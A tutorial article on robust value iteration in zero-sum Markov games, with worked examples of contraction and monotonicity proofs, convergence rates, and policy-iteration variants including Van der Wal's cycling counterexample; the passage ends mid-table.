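# Robust value iteration in two-player zero-sum Markov games: convergence, monotonicity and the discount factor

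## Markov games, discounting and uncertain models

In a zero-sum Markov game, two players each choose an action at every step, a reward follows, and the game moves at random to a next state. One player maximises the discounted sum of rewards, in which later rewards count for less, and the other minimises it. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model and a procedure for finding how much each player can guarantee. Robust value iteration extends that procedure to games whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in a given set. It computes how much the maximising player can guarantee whichever probabilities in the set are the true ones.

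A policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, needs such a guarantee on its return when it is trained in a simulator. In use, it will meet an opponent that took no part in the training, and dynamics that differ from the simulated ones. According to *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even small differences in the dynamics can severely degrade a policy that is optimal for the simulator.

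In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 learning algorithms, 14 of them built for robustness, and tested the frozen policies under 220 perturbations of the environment. Scores fell as the perturbations grew. The robust methods outscored the standard ones by 10.3 points on a normalised scale under the mildest shifts and by 5.1 under the strongest. In two tasks that combined several kinds of shift, changes in the dynamics lowered scores the most, and under the full combination the strongest online and offline methods both fell below half their unperturbed scores.

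Policies can also fail against unfamiliar opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a new learner, the exploiter, trains against a frozen policy until it stops improving. The exploiter won more than half of its games against every policy in the comparison. A good record against other agents does not guarantee a good result against a learner trained to exploit the policy. In the card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026), closely matched agents differed by 28 points against a learner trained to beat them, though with only one run per agent.

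Results like these show how much harm one shift or one exploiter can do, but another might do more. A guarantee has to hold against every opponent and every model in a stated set, so it requires an exact description of the game.

### The parts of the game

The game has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, and a reward r(s, a, b) that depends on the state s, the maximiser's action a and the minimiser's action b. The transition kernel P gives the probability of each next state for every triple (s, a, b). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions.

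In the version described in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019), both players see the current state, act simultaneously and then learn what the other did. Acting simultaneously puts a predictable player at a disadvantage, so each may use a mixed action, a probability distribution over the available actions. A policy is stationary if its mixed action depends only on the current state. More general policies may also use the step number or the whole history of play. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that with one player and a known model, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, so the player doesn't need to randomise. A game with two states is enough to show that this is no longer true against an opponent.

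In this example, a system is either running or failed. While it is running, the maximiser earns 1 per step, including the step on which it fails. Each player picks action A or action B. The maximiser is like a defender who must guess where an attacker will strike. If the two actions match, the system is still running at the next step with probability 0.9; if they differ, with probability 0.5. The failed state is absorbing, meaning play never leaves it, and its reward is 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

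### The value of a matrix game

Freeze the state and look at a single decision. What remains is a matrix game: the maximiser picks a row, the minimiser picks a column, and the entry is the amount that the maximiser receives. For example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 |

A maximiser who always plays Top is guaranteed only 0, since the minimiser can answer with Right. Always playing Bottom guarantees 1, and mixing the two can guarantee more. If the maximiser plays Top with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p against Left and 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p against Right. The guarantee is the smaller of the two, and it is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/4, which gives 1.5. The minimiser can hold the expected payoff to 1.5, whichever row the maximiser plays, by playing Left and Right with probability 1/2 each.

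John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two calculations agree in every finite matrix game. The highest payoff the maximiser can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser, and this common number is the value of the matrix game.

The same calculation applies to the running system, with the probability of staying in running as the payoff:

| | Minimiser plays A | Minimiser plays B |
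|---|---|---|
| Maximiser plays A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Maximiser plays B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the maximiser plays A with probability p, the staying probability is 0.5 + 0.4p when the minimiser plays A and 0.9 − 0.4p when the minimiser plays B. The two are equal at p = 1/2, where both are 0.7. By symmetry, a minimiser who also plays each action with probability 1/2 keeps the staying probability at 0.7 whatever the maximiser does, so this stage game has value 0.7. A maximiser who does not randomise can guarantee only 0.5.

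The probability 0.7 applies to only one step, but the players care about all the steps. The dynamic game becomes a matrix game at a given state if each entry is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. But that value is also unknown, and it depends on the same kind of matrix one step later. The discount factor and the idea of a fixed point deal with this circularity.

### Two readings of the discount factor

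The discount factor gamma, written γ, is at least 0 and less than 1. It multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay, so that rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … add up to

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. (Game theorists often write λ for 1 − γ and multiply all payoffs by it, as Renault does, so that the same stream is worth 1. Under that convention, *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games* (2018) points out, the discounted total is a weighted average of the payoffs at each stage.)

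The discount factor γ can be read as a time preference, since people and firms would rather have a reward sooner. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) expresses this preference as an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 11 per cent per step when γ = 0.9.

The discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that play continues after each step, rather than as a measure of impatience. Suppose that rewards keep their full weight, but that play stops with probability 1 − γ after every step, whatever the players do. The reward at step t arrives only if play has not stopped at any of the t earlier chances, which has probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. At γ = 0.9, play lasts ten steps on average. The subject began with similar games. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* describes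 Shapley's games as ones in which every step has a non-zero probability of ending play, whatever actions the players choose.

*Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010) applies this equivalence by building the discount into the transition probabilities as a chance of moving to an absorbing state. When the system is running and the players' actions match, it keeps running with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The discount ends play with probability 0.10, and the system fails with probability 0.09.

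The stopping interpretation also gives a way to choose γ. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that a controller samples once an hour and that should have a 70 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. Solving for γ gives roughly 0.999998, so, according to the paper, long-lived engineering systems are likely to have discount factors extremely close to one. However, a constant γ is a poor model of an ending that depends on states or actions, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* also notes. The running system therefore includes failure in the transition kernel, because it depends on the players, and uses γ only for what lies outside their control.

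### Operators and fixed points

A value function v assigns each state a number, the value of play from that state. An operator turns one value function into another. Each operator used here turns v into the values the states would have if the game lasted one more step and then ended with a final reward given by v.

The simplest case is one where nobody optimises. Suppose that the players in the running system always match. The operator F is then

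(Fv)(running) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 v(running) + 0.1 v(failed)]

(Fv)(failed) = 0.9 v(failed)

Grand-Clément defines the two properties that the theory depends on. An operator is monotone if raising its input never lowers its output. For F, this means that whenever u(s) ≤ v(s) in every state, (Fu)(s) ≤ (Fv)(s) in every state. This holds because F multiplies values only by probabilities and by γ, which are never negative.

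The second property concerns distance. Measure how far apart two value functions are by their largest difference over states, written ‖u − v‖. An operator is a contraction if some fixed factor below one shrinks this distance for every pair u and v. When the factor is γ, the operator is a gamma-contraction:

‖Fu − Fv‖ ≤ γ‖u − v‖

Because probabilities add up to one, if u and v differ by at most d in each state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces that bound to γd. This contraction property does not imply monotonicity, nor does monotonicity imply contraction. On ordinary numbers, the map from x to −x/2 is a contraction that reverses order, while the map from x to x + 1 preserves order but leaves the distance between any two numbers unchanged.

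A fixed point is a value function that the operator leaves unchanged, Fv = v. This resolves the earlier circularity, since today's values agree with the continuation values used to compute them. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the operator repeatedly converges to it from any starting point, with the error after n rounds at most γⁿ times the initial error. For matched play, v(failed) = 0 and v(running) = 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.26. Starting from zero, the first four updates give running the values 1, 1.81, 2.47 and 3.00, which are the expected discounted rewards over one, two, three and four steps. The gap to 5.26 shrinks by a factor of 0.81 each time, slightly faster than the general bound of 0.9, because the value of failed is correct from the start.

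If the players never matched, running would be worth 1/(1 − 0.45), about 1.82. The value of the actual game, in which one player tries to match and the other tries not to, must lie between the two.

Convergence slows as γ approaches one. At γ = 0.9, the bound guarantees an error ten times smaller after 22 rounds. At γ = 0.99 this takes 230 rounds, and for the 20-year process above, more than a million. Grand-Clément gives the general rule that the computation needed by most algorithms for discounted problems scales with 1/(1 − γ).

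### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

All these numbers depend on a transition kernel that has to be estimated, either from finite observations or by building a simulator. The nominal model is the single best estimate of this kernel. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well in the nominal model may do badly in a nearby one, because returns depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and an error at one step compounds over all later steps. In the running system with matched play, lowering the staying probability from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the value of running by about a third, from 5.26 to 1/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 3.57.

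The robust approach replaces the single estimate with an uncertainty set, a set of transition models assumed to contain the true one. When the estimate comes from data, the set can be based on confidence intervals, which are wider for transitions with fewer observations. An imagined adversary, called Nature in the literature, then picks the worst model in the set. In *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, Zhou and Wei (2026) add Nature to a two-player game with a single payoff, which the maximiser tries to raise and the minimiser and Nature try to lower. Their example is a defender who faces a strategic attacker under uncertain failures. The maximiser's guarantee no longer applies if the true model lies outside the set, and if the set is very large, the maximiser can guarantee only a low payoff.

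A common choice for the set is every distribution within a given distance of the nominal one. The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn the first into the second, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Turning (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) means moving 0.1 from the first outcome to the third, so the distance is 0.1. Zhou and Wei also allow other measures of distance, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares distributions through the logarithms of their probability ratios.

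In the uncertain version of the running system, Nature may move up to 0.1 of probability between the running and failed states for each pair of actions. The failed state remains absorbing.

| Actions | Nominal staying probability | Range open to Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Differ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The set is rectangular, meaning that Nature's choice for one pair of actions does not restrict its choice for another. If the radius is reduced from 0.1 to zero, Nature has only one option, and the game becomes an ordinary Markov game in which both players know the transition probabilities.

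## 1953 to 1965: why value iteration converges when the game is known

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that when both players know the transition probabilities, repeatedly solving one-step matrix games leads to the values they can guarantee. In 1965 David Blackwell, studying problems with a single decision-maker, gave two conditions that explain why such a procedure converges. The same conditions carry over to games with uncertain transition probabilities.

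### Games that stop

Shapley introduced the first general dynamic model of a game. At every step, play stops with positive probability for every state and pair of actions, and this takes the place of a discount factor. Since there are finitely many states and actions, the smallest stopping probability, q, is above zero. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, restates the model and its proofs step by step.

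Play therefore survives t steps with probability at most (1 − q)ᵗ. If no single payoff is larger than M in size, the expected total cannot be larger than

M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + … = M/q

so the game has a finite expected payoff even though nothing limits its length. A discounted game is the special case in which every stopping probability is 1 − γ, so the bound becomes M/(1 − γ).

The procedure itself starts from any guess v at the values of the states. At each state s, write down the matrix game whose entry for actions a and b is the reward now plus the discounted average of v over the next state, and replace v(s) by the value of that matrix game. In symbols, with "val" for the value of a matrix game,

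(T₀v)(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′. The subscript in T₀ marks the case of zero uncertainty about P. Value iteration applies T₀ repeatedly, usually starting from v₀ = 0. The k-th iterate vₖ is then the value of the game cut off after k steps. Renault proves this by induction: in a game of k + 1 steps, a player can first play optimally in the matrix game with continuation values vₖ, and then play optimally in the k steps that are left.

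For the running system, the failed state keeps the value 0. In the running state every matrix entry is 1 + 0.9 × (staying probability) × v(running). The matrix of staying probabilities has value 0.7, with both players choosing A and B equally often. Multiplying a matrix by a positive number and adding 1 does the same to its value, so each round computes

new v(running) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × v(running) = 1 + 0.63 v(running)

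Starting from zero, the iterates are 1, 1.63, 2.03 and 2.28, and they approach 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.70. The maximiser can guarantee at least 2.70, and the minimiser can prevent the maximiser from getting more. This number lies between 1.82, the payoff if the players never match, and 5.26, the payoff if they always do.

The symmetry of this example hides something, which is that optimal mixed actions usually change from round to round. They do in a small game that Renault solves, which has one state where the players' choices matter:

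| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 now, and the same choice again next step | 1 now and at every later step |
| Bottom | 1 now and at every later step | 0 now and at every later step |

At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10. If the continuing state is worth x, the matrix entries are 0.9x and 10 in the top row and 10 and 0 in the bottom row. The maximiser does best by playing Top with probability 10/(20 − 0.9x), which gives a value of 100/(20 − 0.9x). Starting from x = 0, the first three iterations give probabilities of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70 for Top, and values of 5, 6.45 and 7.05. The probability tends to 0.76 and the value to 10/(1 + √0.1) ≈ 7.60.

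That limit is irrational, although every reward, every probability and the discount factor are rational. This cannot happen with one player, because some deterministic stationary policy is optimal and its value solves a system of linear equations. In a two-player game, a finite number of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on the data may not produce the exact value, and often can give at most an approximation with a known error.

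### Blackwell's two conditions

Blackwell's conditions, applied to T₀, are these.

1. T₀ is monotone.
2. T₀ discounts constants. Adding the same number c to v in every state adds γc to T₀v in every state, or T₀(v + c) = T₀v + γc.

Monotonicity again holds because probabilities are never negative. If u is at most v in every state, each entry of the matrix game for u is at most the matching entry for v. Raising the entries of a matrix game cannot lower its value, because the maximiser can keep the same mixed action and receive at least as much against every column.

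The second condition holds because the probabilities of the next states add up to one. Adding c to v in every state therefore adds c to each average and γc to each entry. This leaves the best mixed actions unchanged and raises the value by γc.

To derive the contraction, take two value functions u and v and let d = ‖u − v‖.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| u ≤ v + d | d is the largest difference |
| T₀u ≤ T₀(v + d) | T₀ is monotone |
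| T₀u ≤ T₀v + γd | T₀ discounts constants |
| T₀v ≤ T₀u + γd | the same three steps with u and v exchanged |
| ‖T₀u − T₀v‖ ≤ γd | the last two lines together |

The discount factor enters only in the third line. In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin applies the argument to an undiscounted operator, where adding c to the input may add as much as c to the output. The conclusion then weakens to ‖T₀u − T₀v‖ ≤ d, so distances cannot grow but may not shrink.

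The 1953 proof, as Kalogiannis gives it, starts from the fact that the values of two matrix games differ by at most the largest difference between their entries. In a stopping game, the probabilities of moving to another state add up to at most 1 − q, so the entries computed from u and v differ by at most (1 − q)d. The update is therefore a contraction with factor 1 − q. Blackwell's argument gives the same result, because its second condition requires only that adding a positive c to the input adds at most a fixed fraction of c to the output.

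Neither property of the probabilities is enough on its own. Suppose a badly built model gives two next states the weights 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to one and so satisfy the second property. The value functions (0, 0) and (1, −1) are 1 apart, but their weighted sums are 0 and 2, which are still 1.8 apart after discounting by 0.9.

The argument also depends on the players having opposed interests, because this gives every matrix game a single value that rises with its entries. Sorin points out in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that the corresponding construction is not monotone in non-zero-sum games. Stationary equilibria still exist in those games, but the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which does not provide an iteration that converges to an equilibrium.

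### From the fixed point to optimal policies

Since T₀ is a contraction, the distance between successive iterates is at most γ times the previous distance, so the iterates converge to a limit V with T₀V = V. This is the only fixed point. If W is also a fixed point, then ‖V − W‖ = ‖T₀V − T₀W‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, so W = V because γ < 1.

This makes V the unique solution of an equation. It is a further claim that V(s) is what the players can guarantee in the infinite game, where the opponent may use the whole history of play. Sorin proves it with a sum in which most terms cancel. Let the maximiser use, in each state, a mixed action that is optimal in the matrix game with continuation values V. Whatever the minimiser does at step t, and for whatever reason,

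expected value of [ rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) ] ≥ V(sₜ)

because the value of that matrix game is V(sₜ). Multiply this inequality by γᵗ, take expectations and add up the steps from 0 to n − 1. Every V term except the first and the last cancels, which leaves

expected value of [ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ) ] ≥ V(s₀)

As n grows, the term γⁿV(sₙ) goes to zero, so the maximiser's expected discounted reward is at least V(s₀). A minimiser who plays optimally in the same matrix games holds it to at most V(s₀), by the same calculation with the inequality reversed. So V is the value of the game, and both players have optimal stationary policies, against which an opponent gains nothing by using the history of play.

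The same sum bounds the loss when the mixed actions are only nearly optimal. If the maximiser loses up to ε in each matrix game, it loses at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ) over the whole game, which is 10ε when γ = 0.9.

### How fast, and how close

Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and after k rounds from a start at zero

‖vₖ − V‖ ≤ γᵏ‖0 − V‖ ≤ γᵏ/(1 − γ)

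UCSB's *Dynamic Programming Lecture #15* reaches the same expression, for a single controller, by cutting off the sum of rewards. The k-th iterate leaves out everything from step k onwards, and those rewards can add up to at most γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + … = γᵏ/(1 − γ). Solving for k gives the number of rounds that guarantees an error of at most 0.01:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Rounds for an error of 0.01 |
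|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

No better bound holds for all games, because a system with a reward of 1 at every step forever has an error of exactly γᵏ/(1 − γ). The running system's error shrinks much faster, to 0.63 times its previous value each round, so 13 rounds are enough. It shrinks faster because failure as well as discounting reduces the weight of later rewards.

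Monotonicity can also show whether the iterates lie above or below V. If rewards are non-negative and iteration starts from the zero function, the first iterate is at least zero. T₀ preserves order, so applying it to both sides shows that the second iterate is at least as large as the first, and so on. The iterates never decrease, and since they converge to V, each is a lower bound on it. Similarly, if T₀ lowers the starting function, the iterates are upper bounds. If the running state starts at 10 and the failed state at 0, four rounds lower the running state's estimate to 3.85. Four rounds from zero raise it to 2.28, so the true value lies between the two.

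The bound γᵏ/(1 − γ) assumes a start at zero and exact updates. A more flexible check uses the Bellman residual ‖T₀v − v‖, the largest change that one more round would make, which anyone can compute for any v without knowing V. By the triangle inequality,

‖v − V‖ ≤ ‖v − T₀v‖ + ‖T₀v − T₀V‖ ≤ ‖v − T₀v‖ + γ‖v − V‖

and so the error of v is at most its residual divided by 1 − γ.

Usually the players want policies as well as values. A pair of policies is greedy for v if, in each state, both players use optimal mixed actions in the matrix game with continuation values v. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that neither player can gain more than

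2γ/(1 − γ) × ‖T₀v − v‖

by abandoning a greedy policy while the other player keeps to theirs. The proof rests on a general fact about a gamma-contraction F with fixed point w:

‖w − Fv‖ ≤ γ‖w − v‖ ≤ γ‖w − Fv‖ + γ‖Fv − v‖

Moving the middle term to the left gives ‖w − Fv‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × ‖Fv − v‖. Now apply this to two operators. One holds both greedy policies fixed, and its fixed point is what the pair actually earns. The other holds only the minimiser's policy fixed and lets the maximiser choose freely, and its fixed point is the most the maximiser could earn against that policy. Both operators turn v into T₀v, because greedy mixed actions are optimal in the matrix games for v. Both fixed points therefore lie within γ/(1 − γ) times the residual of the same function T₀v, and so within twice that distance of each other. The argument for the minimiser is the mirror image. (The last line of the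 published proof exchanges the two players' best-response values, but the inequalities above it do give the result.)

At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 18, and at 0.99 it is 198. In the running system the residual after k rounds is 0.63ᵏ, so the bound guarantees an equilibrium to within 0.01 after 17 rounds, although the greedy policies are exactly optimal from the first round on.

In Renault's small game, the bound is very loose when the value estimates are inaccurate. If the continuing state is valued at 0 and the other states at their true values, both greedy policies mix equally, and the maximiser earns 6.45. The maximiser would gain 2.64 by always playing Top instead. The residual is 5, so the bound allows a gain of 90, although no policy can earn more than 10 in this game. The bound becomes informative only once the residual is small compared with 1 − γ.

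Each round also requires solving one matrix game per state. Badger and colleagues do this with a linear program, which a computer solves to finite precision. If each update is off by at most δ, then each round multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds at most δ, so the total error settles at or below δ/(1 − γ). The iterates therefore still approach V, but inexact solutions limit how close they can get. When γ is close to one, the number of rounds is the bigger problem, and from 1966 onwards it led researchers to faster algorithms, some of which can fail to converge.

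### The running system without discounting

If γ = 1, the third line of the derivation no longer has a factor below 1, so Blackwell's conditions do not give a contraction. Value iteration still converges in the running system because failure ends the rewards. Each round computes 1 + 0.7 v(running), so the first four iterates from zero are 1, 1.70, 2.19 and 2.53, and the limit is 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.33. If failure counts as the end of play, this is a stopping game in Shapley's sense with q = 0.1, because the system fails with probability 0.1 even when the players match. Shapley's 1953 theorem then applies without a discount factor.

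The failed state's value does have to start at zero. When the failed state is an ordinary state and γ = 1, the operator never changes its value. If that value starts at c, the running state's value tends to c + 3.33, so each c gives a different fixed point.

Stopping with positive probability under *every* pair of actions is a strong requirement. For problems with one decision-maker, *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* replaces it with conditions defined in terms of policies that are certain to reach an end state. Under these conditions, value iteration converges to the unique solution from any starting point, even though the operator need not be a contraction.

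In a game, the players may have reasons to keep play going, and then an undiscounted equation can have false solutions. An example from Sorin has one state in which play continues, and takes this form if there are no rewards before the end:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | play continues | play ends, payoff 0 |
| Bottom | play ends, payoff 1 | play continues |

A minimiser who always plays Right keeps the total payoff at 0, so the game's value is 0. But if value iteration assigns the continuing state any value x between 0 and 1, the matrix with rows (x, 0) and (1, x) has value x again. Every number from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point, and value iteration that starts at 0.5 stays there. With any discount factor γ below one, the update turns x into γx, and the iterates converge to the correct value of 0.

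*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* studies games that never end. If such a game gives a reward of 1 at every step, the undiscounted total is infinite, and value iteration's estimate grows by 1 each round without limit. Comparing policies by average reward per step avoids the infinite total, but proving convergence then requires other arguments, which researchers extended to robust games from 2023 onwards.

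## 1966 to 2025: faster algorithms that can fail to converge

Value iteration can need thousands of rounds when γ is close to one. Each round solves a matrix game in every state, which gives a mixed action for each player. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, points out that Shapley's procedure doesn't use these actions and passes only the values to the next round. Policy iteration keeps the actions as policies and computes their values over the infinite game. It always converges with one decision-maker, but with two players the version that needs the least computation can cycle forever.

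### Policy iteration with one decision-maker

Ronald Howard's policy iteration (1960) alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the value function w of the current policy π. Since π determines all the probabilities, w solves a system of linear equations, one for each state. Improvement then replaces π with a policy π′ that is greedy for w.

Suppose the minimiser in the running system always plays A, so only the maximiser has a decision to make. A maximiser who always plays B earns 1.82. Playing A for one step and then returning to B would earn 1 + 0.81 × 1.82 ≈ 2.47, so the greedy policy is A. Evaluating that policy gives 5.26, the best possible value. Value iteration starting from 1.82 would need 28 rounds to come within 0.01 of it.

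Monotonicity explains why the new policy is never worse. Let F_π be the operator for one step of play under π, so that F_π w = w. The greedy policy does at least as well as π over one step:

F_π′ w = T₀w ≥ F_π w = w

Applying the monotone operator F_π′ repeatedly to both sides preserves the inequality, and the left side converges to w′, the value of the new policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves in this way that w′ ≥ T₀w ≥ w, so a round of policy iteration raises the value at least as much as a round of value iteration from the same w. If T₀w = w, the policy is already optimal. Otherwise the value rises in at least one state, so no policy can recur, and the procedure stops because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

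Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) prove in *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)* that policy iteration is a form of Newton's method, which replaces a curve with a tangent line and solves the resulting linear problem. With a single unknown value x, each action gives a straight line, its reward plus a multiple of x, and T₀x is the height of the highest line at x. Evaluating the greedy policy means finding where that line equals x. Since no line rises above T₀, this point cannot exceed the true value. Near the solution, convergence is quadratic, meaning that each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one.

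### Re-optimising the opponent

In a game, the value of the maximiser's policy depends on what the minimiser does. Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp's algorithm of 1966, which they designed for average rewards and which others carried over to discounted games, assumes the worst. It evaluates the maximiser's policy against the minimiser's best reply, then makes the maximiser greedy for the resulting values. (The players' roles can be exchanged.)

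The earlier proof survives this change. Redefine F_π v as the lowest value to which the minimiser can hold the maximiser in one step when the maximiser uses π and v follows. This operator is still monotone, and a greedy policy still satisfies F_π′ w = T₀w, so again w′ ≥ T₀w ≥ w. Also, w′ cannot exceed the game's value V, because it is what π′ guarantees against every opponent. Together these facts give

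0 ≤ V − w′ ≤ T₀V − T₀w ≤ γ‖V − w‖

in every state. The values rise towards V from below, and the error shrinks by at least the factor γ each round.

Evaluation takes most of the computation in Hoffman and Karp's algorithm, because finding the minimiser's best reply means solving a complete one-agent problem in every round. Van der Wal (1984), in *Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, describes a compromise that holds one player's policy fixed and runs only λ rounds of value iteration for the other player. With λ = 1 this is ordinary value iteration, and as λ grows without limit it becomes Hoffman and Karp's algorithm. The compromise converges for every λ. For one-agent problems, *Modified Policy Iteration Algorithms for Discounted Markov Decision Problems* shows that the corresponding method converges at least as fast as value iteration.

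### Fixing both policies

M. A. Pollatschek and B. Avi-Itzhak proposed a much cheaper evaluation in 1969, in *Algorithms for Stochastic Games with Geometrical Interpretation*. Each round solves the matrix games for the current estimate v, takes the greedy policies of both players, and computes what this pair earns if neither player ever changes policy. With both policies fixed, evaluation is a linear system again. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the pair and I is the identity matrix, the new estimate is

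v′ = v + (I − γP)⁻¹ (T₀v − v)

This is a Newton step for the equation T₀v − v = 0. It is much faster in Renault's small game, whose value is about 7.597. Every method in the table starts from an estimate of 0.

| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman and Karp | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.45 |
| 2 | 6.45 | 6.45 | 7.52 |
| 3 | 7.05 | 7.05 | 7.597 |

After three rounds, the Newton estimate is off by 0.0004 and the others by 0.55. Hoffman and Karp's algorithm gives exactly the same estimates as value iteration here, even though it also solves a one-agent problem each round. Raghavan reports that in Michèle Breton's experiments on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm was the fastest whenever it converged.

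Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence only under a condition on γ and the transitions. As Raghavan states it, the largest value over states s of

Σ [ max P(s′ | s, a, b) − min P(s′ | s, a, b) ]

must be at most (1 − γ)/γ, where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum and minimum run over action pairs (a, b). The sum measures how strongly the players influence where play goes next. In the running system the staying probability varies by 0.4 and so does the failure probability, which makes 0.8. At γ = 0.9 the limit is only 0.11, and the condition would hold only for γ up to about 0.56. The algorithm nevertheless solves the running system in one round from any positive estimate, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

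Van der Wal notes that convergence is also certain, whatever the transitions, if γ is below 1/3. To see why, let F be the operator that holds the greedy pair for v fixed, so that Fv = T₀v and Fv′ = v′. Then

‖FV − V‖ ≤ ‖FV − Fv‖ + ‖T₀v − T₀V‖ ≤ 2γ‖v − V‖

and since F is a gamma-contraction with fixed point v′, the distance from V to v′ is at most ‖FV − V‖/(1 − γ). One round therefore multiplies the error by at most 2γ/(1 − γ), which is below one exactly when γ < 1/3. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 18, and the argument proves nothing.

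### A game in which the algorithm cycles

In 1973 Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair published a proof that Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's algorithm always converges. Van der Wal showed in 1978, with a very small game, that the proof is wrong and cannot be repaired. The game has one state in which the players choose, with value x, and an absorbing state worth 0. The matrix game for x is

| | Left | Right |
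|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 + 0.75x | 6 + 0.25x |
| Bottom | 2 + 0.75x | 1 + 0.75x |

The multiples of x combine discounting with the chance of staying in the state. For example, γ could be 0.75, with play certain to stay except under Top and Right, where it stays with probability 1/3. The true value is 8, with Top and Right as the optimal actions. Starting from 0, the algorithm never finds them:

| Estimate | Value of the matrix game | Optimal actions | What that pair earns |
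|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Top, Left | 3/(1 − 0.75) = 12 |
| 12 | 10 | Bottom, Right | 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 |
| 4 | 6 | Top, Left | 12 |

After that the estimates alternate between 12 and 4. Value iteration starts at 0 and gives 3, 5.25, 6.94 and 7.73, approaching 8.

The operator is monotone here, as in every zero-sum Markov game, and in each round this has the same effect as it did with one agent. At the estimate 4, the matrix game has value 6, so T₀ raises the estimate, and the next one must be at least 6. At 12, the matrix game has value 10, so the next estimate must be at most 10. But monotonicity doesn't stop the estimates from passing the true value, 8. Hoffman and Karp's estimates never pass V because the minimiser always replies as well as possible to the maximiser's current policy. Here the minimiser's choice of Left is optimal only while x is below 6, but evaluation keeps that choice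 fixed forever, which carries the estimate past 8 to 12, where Right would be better. The estimate then falls back past 8 to 4 because evaluation keeps the maximiser playing Bottom even after the estimate has dropped below 10.

Bertsekas (2021), in *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control*, explains the failure geometrically. For a single maximiser, T₀ is the highest of several lines, so it bends only upwards. For a single minimiser it bends only downwards, and in a game it can bend both ways. Van der Wal's operator has slope 0.75 up to x = 6, slope 0.25 from 6 to 10, and slope 0.75 above 10. A Newton step from the middle piece lands exactly on 8, but a step from either outer piece overshoots 8 and lands on the other outer piece.

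### Shorter steps, and a gap in a proof

A standard remedy for a Newton step that overshoots is to shorten it. Filar and Tolwinski (1991), in *On the Algorithm of Pollatschek and Avi-ltzhak*, keep the step's direction but choose its length with a line search. The search tries a full step and then shorter ones until the sum over states of (T₀v − v)² falls by at least a set fraction of what its slope at the current point predicts. This works well in Van der Wal's game, where the full step from 12 to 4 leaves the squared residual at 4, but a half step lands on 8.

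The 1991 paper contains a theorem that the modified algorithm always converges to the value of the game. In 2016 Julien Pérolat and coauthors said they suspected a gap in its proof, and Badger and colleagues confirmed this with a counterexample. Their game has three states and γ = 0.6. Only the minimiser has a choice of actions, and only in state 1.

| State | Minimiser's action | Reward | Next state |
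|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b₁ | −√2/2 | 3 |
| 1 | b₂ | −√2/2 | 2 |
| 2 | only one | −1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | only one | 1/2 | 3 |

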